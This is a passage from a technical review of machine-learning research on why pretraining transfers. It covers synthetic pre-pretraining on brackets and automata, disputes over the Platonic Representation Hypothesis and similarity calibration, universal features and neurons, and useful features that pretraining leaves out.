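*Logic Before Language* (2026), which uses formal logical derivations for the first phase, notes that many early studies were small. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit lasts in models with up to 7 billion weights. They trained models of three smaller sizes on four mixtures of text, using 21 billion tokens. Training first on interleaved brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in nine of the twelve combinations of size and mixture. Training first on ordinary text made little difference.

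The gain persisted with longer training. On one mixture, a model with 3 billion weights scored 62.3 after a bracket phase and 63 billion tokens of text, while the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The largest model gained 0.6 points on average. Most of these comparisons used a single run per setup, and one of the four mixtures showed no gain at 3 billion weights.

Hu and colleagues suggested that training on brackets prepares a model for grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Only one of the twelve combinations showed a stable improvement. Recall of a word list from earlier in a passage improved in all twelve, and stably in seven. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the model learns long-range retrieval from brackets. As evidence, they note that automata helped about as much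 as brackets, whereas a task of removing duplicates from a list lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. They argue that brackets and automata require the model to find a particular earlier position, while removing duplicates requires only a record of which tokens have appeared.

The retrieval explanation has two weaknesses. A model can predict interleaved brackets by keeping a running count, so that task does not strictly require finding an earlier position either. Copying does require this, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments, training on copying improved recall of word lists without improving the loss on text. Better retrieval may contribute to the benefit, but it does not seem sufficient to produce it.

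In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lower loss brings better linguistic performance. They trained small models first on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music or protein sequences, and then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. After training on the best of these sources, a model needed about 60% as many tokens to reach the final loss of a model trained without this first stage. Performance on linguistic tests barely changed. Training on one kind of automaton raised the average test scores by 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points, too little to rule out chance.

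Training first on English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than training first on any artificial source, and it raised the test averages by 1.2 and 1.3 points. The grammars helped just as much when all tokens were equally common as when a few were very common and most were rare, as with words. Word-like frequencies were therefore not the reason for the grammars' benefit.

Veitsman and colleagues also measured how far the attention weights moved during language training. The weights moved least after training on the sources that lowered the loss most, with a correlation of 0.96. This suggests that the first phase puts the weights in a favorable region. It does not show whether the region is favorable because the weights already perform useful routines or because training happens to go smoothly from there.

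### Why the baselines matter

Stern and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion in October 2026. They compared training that began with brackets, automata or other data against training on ordinary text alone, using the same total amount of computation. Text alone always reached an equal or lower loss. The disagreement with earlier studies comes mostly from differences in what each group compared with the artificial data.

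One difference is the starting weights. Stern and colleagues first repeated an automaton experiment by Lee and colleagues with the original settings and found a similar benefit, 5.4% lower perplexity. Those settings start the embeddings as random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.02 improved the model trained only on language by 9.0%, more than automaton training had, and the gap between training with and without automata disappeared. Lee and colleagues' control with copied weight statistics would probably have missed this, because they replaced the embeddings between the phases. Stern and colleagues did not readjust the amount of automaton data for the new starting weights, so their comparison may slightly understate the benefit of automaton training.

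The comparison also depends on how the text control is trained. Earlier studies restarted the training schedule between the two phases and reset the optimizer, which determines how to adjust each weight. A model needs some kind of transition when it switches from automata to text, but not when it continues on text. Stern and colleagues found that the interruption made the text control worse, so they trained it in one continuous run. Lee and colleagues had also discarded the embeddings of models that started on text in their main comparison. When automata beat text under these conditions, the advantage partly reflects the harm that the switch did to the text control.

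The result also depends on whether the artificial data is added to the text or replaces some of it. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, adding brackets or automata lowered the loss even with the best starting weights, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. When Stern and colleagues fixed the total compute, spending 1% to 10% of it on artificial data never helped. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, training on them again helped more than training on brackets. Artificial data also didn't help a model with 881 million weights and 50 billion training tokens.

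These results do not directly contradict those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who used models up to eight times larger and measured benchmark scores rather than loss. Stern and colleagues also found that some individual benchmark tasks improved while others got worse. But Yamaguchi and colleagues tried only one way of setting the starting weights, and neither group has tested whether the gains in the largest models remain with a better one.

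### Fractals, noise and random labels

Lee and colleagues report that several groups had already pretrained image networks on fractals, random textures or the output of small graphics programs, and that the networks learned representations that transferred well to photographs. This is weaker evidence against shared features than the bracket experiments, because fractals, like ferns and coastlines, have edges and repeat their shapes at different scales. One of those groups argued that such images work because they reproduce the statistics of natural scenes.

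Maennel and colleagues pretrained networks on photographs with random labels, which made the task meaningless. Yu and Guth replaced the photographs too, with random pixels. Both kinds of pretraining could still speed up later training. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (Shinnick et al., 2025) combines the language and image work by warming up vision transformers on procedurally generated data instead of pictures.

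### Data features and computing routines

A stripe detector in a vision model and a direction for animal names in a language model are data features, meaning they respond to properties of the input. A source task can teach them only if its data has those properties, and they are useful only if the target data has them too. An induction head instead performs a computing routine. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, whether the tokens stand for words, brackets or blocks of cells.

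If training first on brackets or cellular automata helps a model learn language, transfer does not require features shared by the two datasets. That refutes the strongest form of the explanation, in which shared features account for all transfer. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they account for most of it, because the reported gains are a few percent of perplexity or a point or two on benchmarks, and some disappear with better starting weights. What a model learns from brackets alone is also of limited use. When Budnikov and Yamshchikov adapted only the input and output layers of bracket-trained models to simple English stories, the loss was between 2.4 and 2.8, compared with 1.2 for a model with all its layers trained on the stories.

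The other reading is that the gain comes from universal routines, which networks learn from brackets, automata and text alike. In support of this, Jiang and colleagues found that the attention layers carry most of the benefit and that shuffling the pretrained weights removes most of it. Lee and colleagues observed that training on automata alone briefly lowered a model's loss on text, and that training on text alone did the same for automata. Induction heads are a plausible candidate for such a routine because they also form in ordinary language models.

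However, nobody has shown that the routines are the same. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, models that had started on automata attended to nearby tokens in early layers and distant ones in late layers, even after language training, while ordinary models did the reverse. Stern and colleagues found that a model's ability to predict artificial sequences began to decline as soon as training switched to text. A model could lose that ability and still keep the routine behind it. But when they mixed artificial data into the whole of training, the ability survived and the loss on text did not improve significantly.

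One explanation is that models learn the same routines from text anyway. The first phase would then give only a temporary head start, which fits the finding that gains present at 100 million tokens were gone by 1 billion. Like edge detectors, universal routines would mainly save training time. These experiments measure only the benefit of learning these routines early, so the routines could still be essential to what a language model eventually does.

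Supporters of the universality claim could widen "feature" to include routines. Guth and Ménard's term "encoding" would allow this, since the weights contain both features and routines. But the claim would then no longer predict that transfer works better between similar kinds of data, so supporters would need another explanation for why features transfer better between random halves of ImageNet than between man-made and natural objects.

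The wider claim would also need new evidence. CKA and comparisons of weight covariances can show that two networks respond to the same properties of an image, but not that they perform the same routine, which one network might carry out in a single attention head and the other across several layers.

The wider definition also makes the claim harder to refute. If everything useful in the weights except their scale counts as a feature, almost any successful transfer confirms it. To make the claim testable, its proponents would have to specify the routines in advance and predict which artificial data teaches them. Hu and colleagues made such a prediction when they expected interleaved brackets to work better than nested ones, but the final losses were nearly equal, at 3.741 and 3.743.

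## Whether large pretrained models arrive at the same representation

Most of the networks compared so far were small and learned from a single dataset. Foundation models are much larger and train on a sizable part of the web, which might leave them less room to differ. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that networks are converging on one representation even when their objectives, training data and types of input differ. They propose that this representation is a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, and a model that learned enough from either kind of data would represent the scene itself.

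### Counting shared neighbors

Huh and colleagues compare two models by which inputs each one places close together. They run the same n inputs through both models and list, for every input, the k inputs with the most similar representations. The neighbor overlap is the average share of these lists that the two models have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the list of input i's nearest neighbors in model A. To compare an image model with a language model, they take pictures from Wikipedia and give the picture to one model and its caption to the other. Suppose k is 10, and two of the image model's ten neighbors for a zebra photograph are also among the language model's ten neighbors for the zebra's caption. The zebra then contributes 0.2 to the average.

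Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data. They grouped the models by average score on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a set of varied image tasks for testing transfer, and used photographs of places to measure how much the models' representations overlapped within each group. The overlap was greater in groups with higher scores.

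The second experiment compared language models with vision models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbors overlapped with those of the vision models, in a roughly linear relation. Language models closer to the image model DINOv2 also did better on common-sense questions and school mathematics. But the overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

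### Why models might converge

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence. First, each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for a model trained on many tasks. Second, if there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it and to find it in training. Third, networks tend toward simple solutions, which keeps large models from fitting the same data in needlessly different ways.

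They also work out an idealized case in which the convergence is exact. A contrastive learner is a model trained to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data and under mild conditions, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If butterflies appear in 1% of all scenes but in 5% of scenes with thistles, the ratio is 5 and the similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. If every picture corresponds to exactly one caption and every caption to one picture, the probabilities are the same for both. A learner trained on captions then arrives at the same similarities as one trained on pictures.

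Real captions do not meet this condition. Most leave out visual details such as the pattern on a butterfly's wing. Huh and colleagues also point out that a photograph cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They accept that two models can agree only on information that both kinds of input contain. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the overlap.

### Similarity and transfer performance

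The link between overlap and transfer scores is the part of this work most relevant to whether universal features explain transfer, but it doesn't show that similarity makes transfer work. A model gets better at sorting butterflies by having good features, whether or not another model arranges photographs in the same way. If there are only a few good sets of features, good models will resemble each other as a side effect. The first of the three proposed causes works this way, since competence at many tasks produces the similarity. Model size and overlapping training data could also raise both similarity and transfer scores.

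The score also depends on the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation comes from both a model and the data run through it, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain the similarity on their own. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that such measures cannot determine what a representation is about, and that a high score may reflect a spurious correlation rather than shared content. For instance, if every butterfly in the test photographs sits on a flower, a model that detects butterflies and a model that detects flowers will place the same photographs near each other.

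To test whether similarity to other models affects transfer, researchers would have to vary a model's similarity without otherwise changing its quality. Huh and colleagues instead compared existing models. Their transfer scores also measure performance on new tasks, not improvement over the same architecture trained from scratch.

A method called stitching comes closer to testing reuse. It joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a small trained layer. In a 2015 study cited by Huh and colleagues, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places, and the combination still performed well. The upper layers could therefore use features that an independently trained network had learned from different pictures. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones, which matches the comparisons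 of weights.

### Chance similarity in wide and deep models

Large models have wider layers, which raise the CKA expected by chance. They also have more layers, which Gröger and colleagues show can inflate the reported similarity too.

To see the effect of width, imagine two layers of 768 units whose activities are independent random numbers, equally spread in all directions. We run 1,024 inputs through both. Each unit in one layer has a small accidental correlation with each unit in the other, and there are 589,824 such pairs. CKA squares the correlations, so they add up instead of canceling. Shi and colleagues give the average score under random pairing as

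chance CKA = √(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1)

where P is a layer's participation ratio, the effective number of directions over which its activity spreads. For independent, evenly spread features of width d, P is about nd/(n + d), so the chance score is about

d / (d + n) = 768 / (768 + 1,024) ≈ 0.43

Doubling the width to 1,536 units raises the chance CKA score to 0.60. Uncorrected CKA can therefore increase with model size even when the models share nothing. Real layers concentrate their activity in fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower at the same width. Neighbor overlap largely avoids this problem because two unrelated models of any width share on average k/(n − 1) of their neighbors, which is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

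Deeper models tend to get higher maximum scores by chance. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model give 288 pairs of layers, while a 24-layer and a 40-layer model give 960. The highest of 960 chance scores will tend to be above the highest of 288. In a simulation with random layers, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

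Null calibration, their shuffling correction, accounts for both effects by repeating the whole analysis with random captions, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores arise by chance, and the threshold τ is the level that at most 5% of these scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

where s is the score with the correct pairing. A CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.44 becomes 0.06/0.56, or about 0.11. A neighbor overlap of 0.14 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.12/0.98, which is still about 0.12.

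Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as the original study. Before calibration, CKA rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterward the correlation was 0.45, and CKA no longer increased systematically with model size. Other measures of overall geometry changed similarly, but the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Comparisons of video and text showed the same difference between measures of overall geometry and neighbor overlap.

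They therefore propose a weaker version, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which models converge on local neighborhoods, meaning that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close they are or on the overall arrangement. Huh and colleagues' evidence still holds, since it was mostly neighbor overlap, but it no longer supports convergence on one complete representation.

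### How fine the agreement is

Ten neighbors out of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, and in such a small set even the closest picture may not be very similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbors in much larger sets. If the query is a car and there are millions of candidates, an image model and a language model may find different good matches. The image model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make of car in a different pose.

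The overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable only when the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the candidate set, at 1% of all candidates. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to 100 to 250 words.

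They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured the models' strength with reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the overlap with DINOv2 leveled off among the stronger models instead of following the trend Huh and colleagues had reported. The trend partly continued when they used measures closer to plain text prediction.

Pairs of models for the same type of input overlapped much more. With millions of candidates, overlaps were between 0.35 and 0.62 for pairs such as DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, or two sizes of one language model. This result matters more for transfer learning, because most people who classify photographs start from a model trained on photographs. It supports the existence claim for vision models in considerable detail. The two sizes of one language model provide weaker support because they are not very independent.

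Shi and colleagues object that matching the same number of neighbors is harder in a larger set, so part of the fall comes from the change of scale. When they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 in their own test, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell by a factor of about 11. The trend for pairs of vision models corresponds to a fall by a factor of about 2.4, and language models that differed only in their random seeds lost almost no overlap. How much two models share thus depends heavily on how differently they were trained.

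### Replies to the calibration study

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading. Neighbor overlap depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA also depends on numerical similarities. A fair comparison needs a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all inputs with the least total length. For 1,024 inputs, each model's tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share that appears in both trees.

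After calibration, this score also generally rose with model capability, and it closely followed neighbor overlap across the 204 pairs, with a correlation of 0.97. You and colleagues then made distances count. They gave each shared link or neighbor a weight of

e^(−|log(D_A / D_B)| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ now sets how much mismatch to tolerate. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost 0 for τ = 0.01. At the strictest of these settings, the average score fell to under 6% of its original value for both neighbors and trees, and the rise with capability flattened. On this account, models converge on relations at every scale and much less on distances.

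The spanning tree may be less global than it looks. Shi and colleagues pointed out in October 2026 that the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor. In their experiments, these links made up about 88% of the links the two models' trees shared, so most of the agreement was local.

Their main objection to calibrating a maximum over layers is that the threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the layers with the highest actual score. Suppose a small language model has a maximum CKA of 0.40 with some vision model, and its highest chance score in any pair of layers is 0.10. A larger model has a maximum of 0.45, but one of its other layers spreads its activity over many directions and has a chance score of 0.30. If the thresholds equal these chance scores, the small model's calibrated score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33, and the larger model's is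 0.15/0.70, or 0.21. Calibration reverses the models' order because of a layer that did not produce the larger model's maximum.

Shi and colleagues measured how the maximum CKA changed with model size in four families of language models. In the table, 1 means the maximum CKA always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
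| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a layer they chose in advance, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction in all four families. The trend also remained in a version of CKA with a chance score of zero at every pair of layers. The calibration procedure may therefore explain why global convergence disappeared.

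This reopens the question without establishing global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the activations before comparing them. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap with the original study's preparation, which limits extreme values. With a simpler preparation that only rescales each representation to the same length, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Since the choice of preparation can reverse even the neighbor-overlap trend, a trend within a single model family is weak evidence for any of the hypotheses.

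More data alone may not make models' representations agree, either. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and rebuild it. Under plain gradient descent, none of the pairs met a strict CKA criterion at any amount of data, because each network's starting weights still affected its final representation. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the pairs agreed reliably once they had enough data. Shi and colleagues also prove, in a small mathematical model, that two contrastive learners with different objectives come to agree on the order of all distances but not on their values. It is less clear whether large networks behave the same way, since several of the researchers' predictions failed in trained image networks.

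### Universal dimensions of image representations

An overall score cannot identify which features two models share, so Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored individual dimensions. These are directions in a layer's activity, found with principal component analysis, which orders them by how much the activity varies along each one. Chen and Bonner tried to predict each dimension's responses to 872 photographs from the activity of another network. They repeated this with every other network in the set and took the median correlation as the dimension's universality. A score of 1 means the other networks contain the same information, possibly spread over many units.

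| Networks | What differs between them | Dimensions scored |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s | Starting weights | 36,596 |
| 19 ImageNet classifiers | Architecture | 149,743 |
| 9 ResNet-50s | Training task | 43,132 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | Random weights | 9,413 |

In all three sets of trained networks, most dimensions scored near 0 and relatively few scored near 1. Scores covered the whole range in between, so the percentage of dimensions counted as universal would depend on the cutoff. Such a count also gives every dimension equal weight, whether it accounts for very little or much of the variation in the layer's activity.

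Chen and Bonner found universal dimensions at every depth they examined, and these dimensions represented more than edges and colors. In the next-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs into people, animals, food and sports. Similarities between photographs based on these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with similarities based on written captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

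Untrained networks also had some universal dimensions, which mostly captured simple properties such as broad differences in brightness, so a high score alone does not prove that a feature is learned. The main comparisons varied the architecture or the task but used much the same training images. In a preliminary comparison, networks trained on objects, complex scenes, faces or places still shared a subset of dimensions.

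Mahner and colleagues scored how universal each dimension of their 162 vision models was by matching dimensions one-to-one between models and correcting the average agreement for chance. Each model had 50 dimensions, and the 8,100 scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Two runs of their method on the same model agreed at about 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of the practical maximum. Universality was therefore a matter of degree, and 80% of models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of scores and another in the bottom quarter.

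They then asked what makes a model's dimensions more universal on average, by comparing models that differed mainly in one respect:

- Architecture made no significant difference among 64 models trained on ImageNet.
- Models trained on the usual ImageNet were as universal as similar models trained on a much larger version of it.
- Seven CLIP models trained on different web collections had more similar scores than seven models chosen at random.
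- The number of weights had almost no correlation with universality (0.08).
- Among models with different self-supervised objectives, no difference was statistically significant.

The training task did matter in one group. Among 25 ResNet-50s trained on the same pictures for different visual tasks, object classification gave the most universal dimensions and noise removal the least. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Training can therefore affect universality, but no single factor explains it among models trained on broad collections of everyday pictures. Some comparisons were also too small to rule out an effect. In one comparison of ten models, one type of self-supervised objective had a large advantage over another, but the difference fell just short of significance.

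A model's average universality is unrelated to its ImageNet accuracy, which does not fit easily with the idea that all strong models are alike. However, Huh and colleagues used different measures, transfer scores and neighbor overlap, so both studies could be right.

In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between categories of objects, such as butterflies and cups. In the least universal tenth, about 71% was within categories, for instance between pictures of different butterflies. This suggests that universal features help most with telling broad categories apart, while a task such as sorting butterflies by species may depend more on features that only some models have. That would be one reason combining separately pretrained networks can help. Neither group tested this idea by measuring transfer with and without the universal dimensions.

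### Recurring neurons and sparse features in language models

Individual neurons in language models recur much less often. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that differed only in their random seeds. Across 100 million tokens, only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as neurons in the other versions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that switching off such universal neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse, and that over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage of training remained so at the next.

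The share may be low because the comparison was between individual neurons, while a feature can be a direction that involves many of them. Researchers look for such directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild a layer's activity from a few of them at a time. But two autoencoders can find different directions in the same model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), only 1.1% to 3.9% of features had a unique match in a second run on the same model. Agreement depends partly on dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that matched across seeds fell from 91.8% with a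 dictionary of 512 features to 54.5% with one of 32,768.

These percentages measure how reliable the method is, not how many features two language models share. They may also understate the agreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contributed little to the model's predictions, and that together they covered much the same part of the layer's activity in every run but divided it into different directions. Two language models with few matching sparse features might still have learned the same things, since two autoencoders trained on a single model can differ just as much.

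## Useful features that pretraining leaves out

If universal features explain transfer, a pretrained network should already have most of the features its target task needs. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue that it often lacks some of them, even when the pretraining data include the target task. They attribute this to an "information saturation bottleneck", in which a network stops learning a feature once other features reduce its training error just as well. The network may therefore lack a feature that added nothing during pretraining but that the target task depends on.

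### Two features and four tasks

Yang and colleagues illustrate the bottleneck with two possible features, φ₁ and φ₂, and four small tasks. Suppose each task is to tell poisonous butterflies from harmless ones in a different region. φ₁ is wing color (+1 for orange, 0 for brown, −1 for blue) and φ₂ is tail length (+1 for long, 0 for medium, −1 for short). The pretraining mixture below gives region 1 a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each.

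| Butterfly | φ₁, φ₂ | Label | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, medium tail | +1, 0 | Poisonous | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Blue, medium tail | −1, 0 | Poisonous | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Brown, long tail | 0, +1 | Harmless | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Brown, short tail | 0, −1 | Harmless | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

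The classifier is linear, so it compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. No linear rule classifies all four kinds correctly. The two poisonous kinds average to (0, 0), and so do the two harmless kinds, so a perfect rule would have to put that point on both sides of the threshold. The best linear rule gets only the rarest kind wrong, here the blue butterflies, for an error of 20%. The rule "orange is poisonous" achieves this with color alone. Tail length can't lower the error further, so a network biased toward using few features drops it.

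Suppose we freeze the network and train a linear probe for each region. In region 1, a threshold between orange and brown makes no errors. In region 2, a threshold between blue and brown also makes no errors, although the pretrained classifier got the blue butterflies wrong. But in regions 3 and 4, the harmless brown butterflies lie between orange and blue on the color scale, so any threshold on color gets at least 25% of the butterflies wrong, while a threshold on tail length would make no errors. If one of the brown kinds were the rarest in the mixture, the network would keep tail length instead of color, and the probes would fail in regions 1 and 2.

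### What the example assumes

The example depends on a bias toward few features, because some rules that use both features also reach 20% error. Yang and colleagues attribute this bias to the usual training algorithm, weight decay and early stopping.

The linear rule matters even more. A rule that ignored the sign of φ₁ ("anything but brown is poisonous") would solve all four tasks with color alone. Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is nearly linear too, because it changes the weights only slightly. If w are the pretrained weights and w′ the fine-tuned ones, then

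f(x; w′) ≈ f(x; w) + Σⱼ (w′ⱼ − wⱼ) · ∂f/∂wⱼ(x; w)

The derivatives depend only on the pretrained network, so fine-tuning amounts to choosing new coefficients for a fixed set of features. This approximation seems doubtful when the target is very different from the source. After Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on chest X-rays, its last layers had almost nothing in common with the pretrained ones.

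Yang and colleagues also assume that some training error remains, because a network with no errors on the whole mixture would already have the features each component task needs. They assume unlimited pretraining data as well, so more of the same data would not recover the missing feature.

### Joining separately trained networks

The best evidence that real networks leave out useful features comes from an earlier experiment. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet several times, changing only the random seed. They froze the networks, concatenated their final-layer features, and trained linear probes on the result. The table gives accuracy in percent. iNaturalist 2018 contains plant and animal photographs sorted by species.

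| Pretrained features | Weights | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.58 | 37.91 | 73.23 |
| One network, twice as wide | 93.9 million | 77.58 | 37.34 | 72.65 |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.46 | 38.71 | 74.81 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained together | 94 million | 75.62 | 41.89 | 74.06 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 million | 78.15 | 46.55 | 78.19 |
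| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 million | 78.36 | 49.65 | 79.61 |

Four separately trained networks beat a single network of equal size by 9.2 points on iNaturalist but by only 0.6 points on ImageNet. Zhang and Bottou explain the contrast with a definition. Let C(Φ) be the lowest error a linear classifier can reach with the features Φ on a given task. One network's features Φ₁ contain information missing from another's, Φ₂, if

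C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C(Φ₂)

Adding Φ₁ to Φ₂ cannot raise the lowest possible error, because a linear classifier can ignore the added features. If that error falls, Φ₁ must supply something the classifier could not get from Φ₂. Zhang and Bottou prove that two networks trained to the lowest possible error on a task carry equivalent information for that task, so joining them does not improve performance on it, but this result does not extend to other tasks. For example, wing color and antenna shape might identify ImageNet's butterfly categories equally well, so one training run could keep color and another antenna shape. A probe might need both to identify a new set of species.

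Having more features does not explain the result. The network four times as wide gives the probe as many features as four joined ResNet-50s, but it scored only 38.71. Training the four together also gave a smaller gain, because one of them learned almost all the useful features. A linear classifier on that network's features fit 74.33% of the ImageNet training pictures, compared with at most 9.25% for each of the others.

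However, some of the gain may come from shared features. If four networks have noisy versions of the same feature, a probe can average out the noise. That counts as new information under the definition above, even though the networks all learned the same feature. The experiment shows that one run leaves out information that others supply, but not how much of that information belongs to features found in only one run.

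Differences between runs can also matter a lot in medical imaging. Zhang and Bottou trained networks on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested them on slides from a fourth. Single networks averaged 66.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Joining the features of 20 networks raised the average to 76.5% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points.

### Features lost during training

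Weight decay is a simple way to test whether pressure toward fewer features hurts transfer. Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then trained a linear probe on CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, weight decay raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 70.4% to 76.8% but lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 78.9% to 75.9%. A network that does better on its training task can therefore have features that are less useful for another task.

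A network may also learn a feature and lose it later. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots during a single training run on photographs of 100 bird species. They tested the snapshots on other species, five species at a time, with one labeled picture of each. The best snapshot scored 59.7%, and all five snapshots joined together scored 72.6%. By the end of the run, the network had lost some useful information.

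Yang and colleagues then asked whether a fixed amount of computation is better used on one network or on several. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 450,000 steps scored 33.7% on iNaturalist with a linear probe. Five networks trained for 80,000 steps each, 400,000 in total, scored 46.2% when joined. On ImageNet, the single network scored slightly higher, at 78.4% against 77.8%. The comparison does not include a single network stopped after 80,000 steps, so part of the gain may come from stopping before useful features disappear. The five networks also need more computation to run after training.

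Yang and colleagues find a similar loss in work by Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson, who trained networks on pictures with a misleading cue that agreed with the label 99% of the time. They then retrained only the last layer on balanced data, where the cue was useless. The networks had learned most of the needed features from the misleading data, but not all. On two such datasets, the retrained networks reached 94% and 81%, while networks trained on balanced data from the start reached 97% and 90%.

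### DNA models and direct training

Yang and colleagues also cite a comparison from genomics. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, took published scores of DNA foundation models on 18 tasks. Ten tasks involve predicting chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. The others involve finding places where genes start, are regulated or have their transcripts cut. Xu and colleagues trained convolutional networks directly on each task, after an automated search had chosen the filter sizes and training settings. These are the average scores of their tuned networks and two of the strongest pretrained models:

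| Model | Ten histone tasks | Eight other tasks | All 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned convolutional networks | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Caduceus-PH, pretrained | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| NT-Multispecies (500 million weights), pretrained | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models miss features that some tasks need, but the individual scores are also consistent with other explanations. The tuned networks beat every pretrained model on seven of the ten histone tasks, while at least one pretrained model beat them on each of the eight non-histone tasks. Two standard convolutional networks, used without the search, averaged 0.69 and 0.68 over all tasks, less than the best pretrained model. The tuned networks may therefore have done better because their architecture suited the histone tasks, or because Xu and colleagues tried up to 200 training settings for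 each candidate architecture. When they cut the training data to a fifth, two pretrained models beat the tuned networks.

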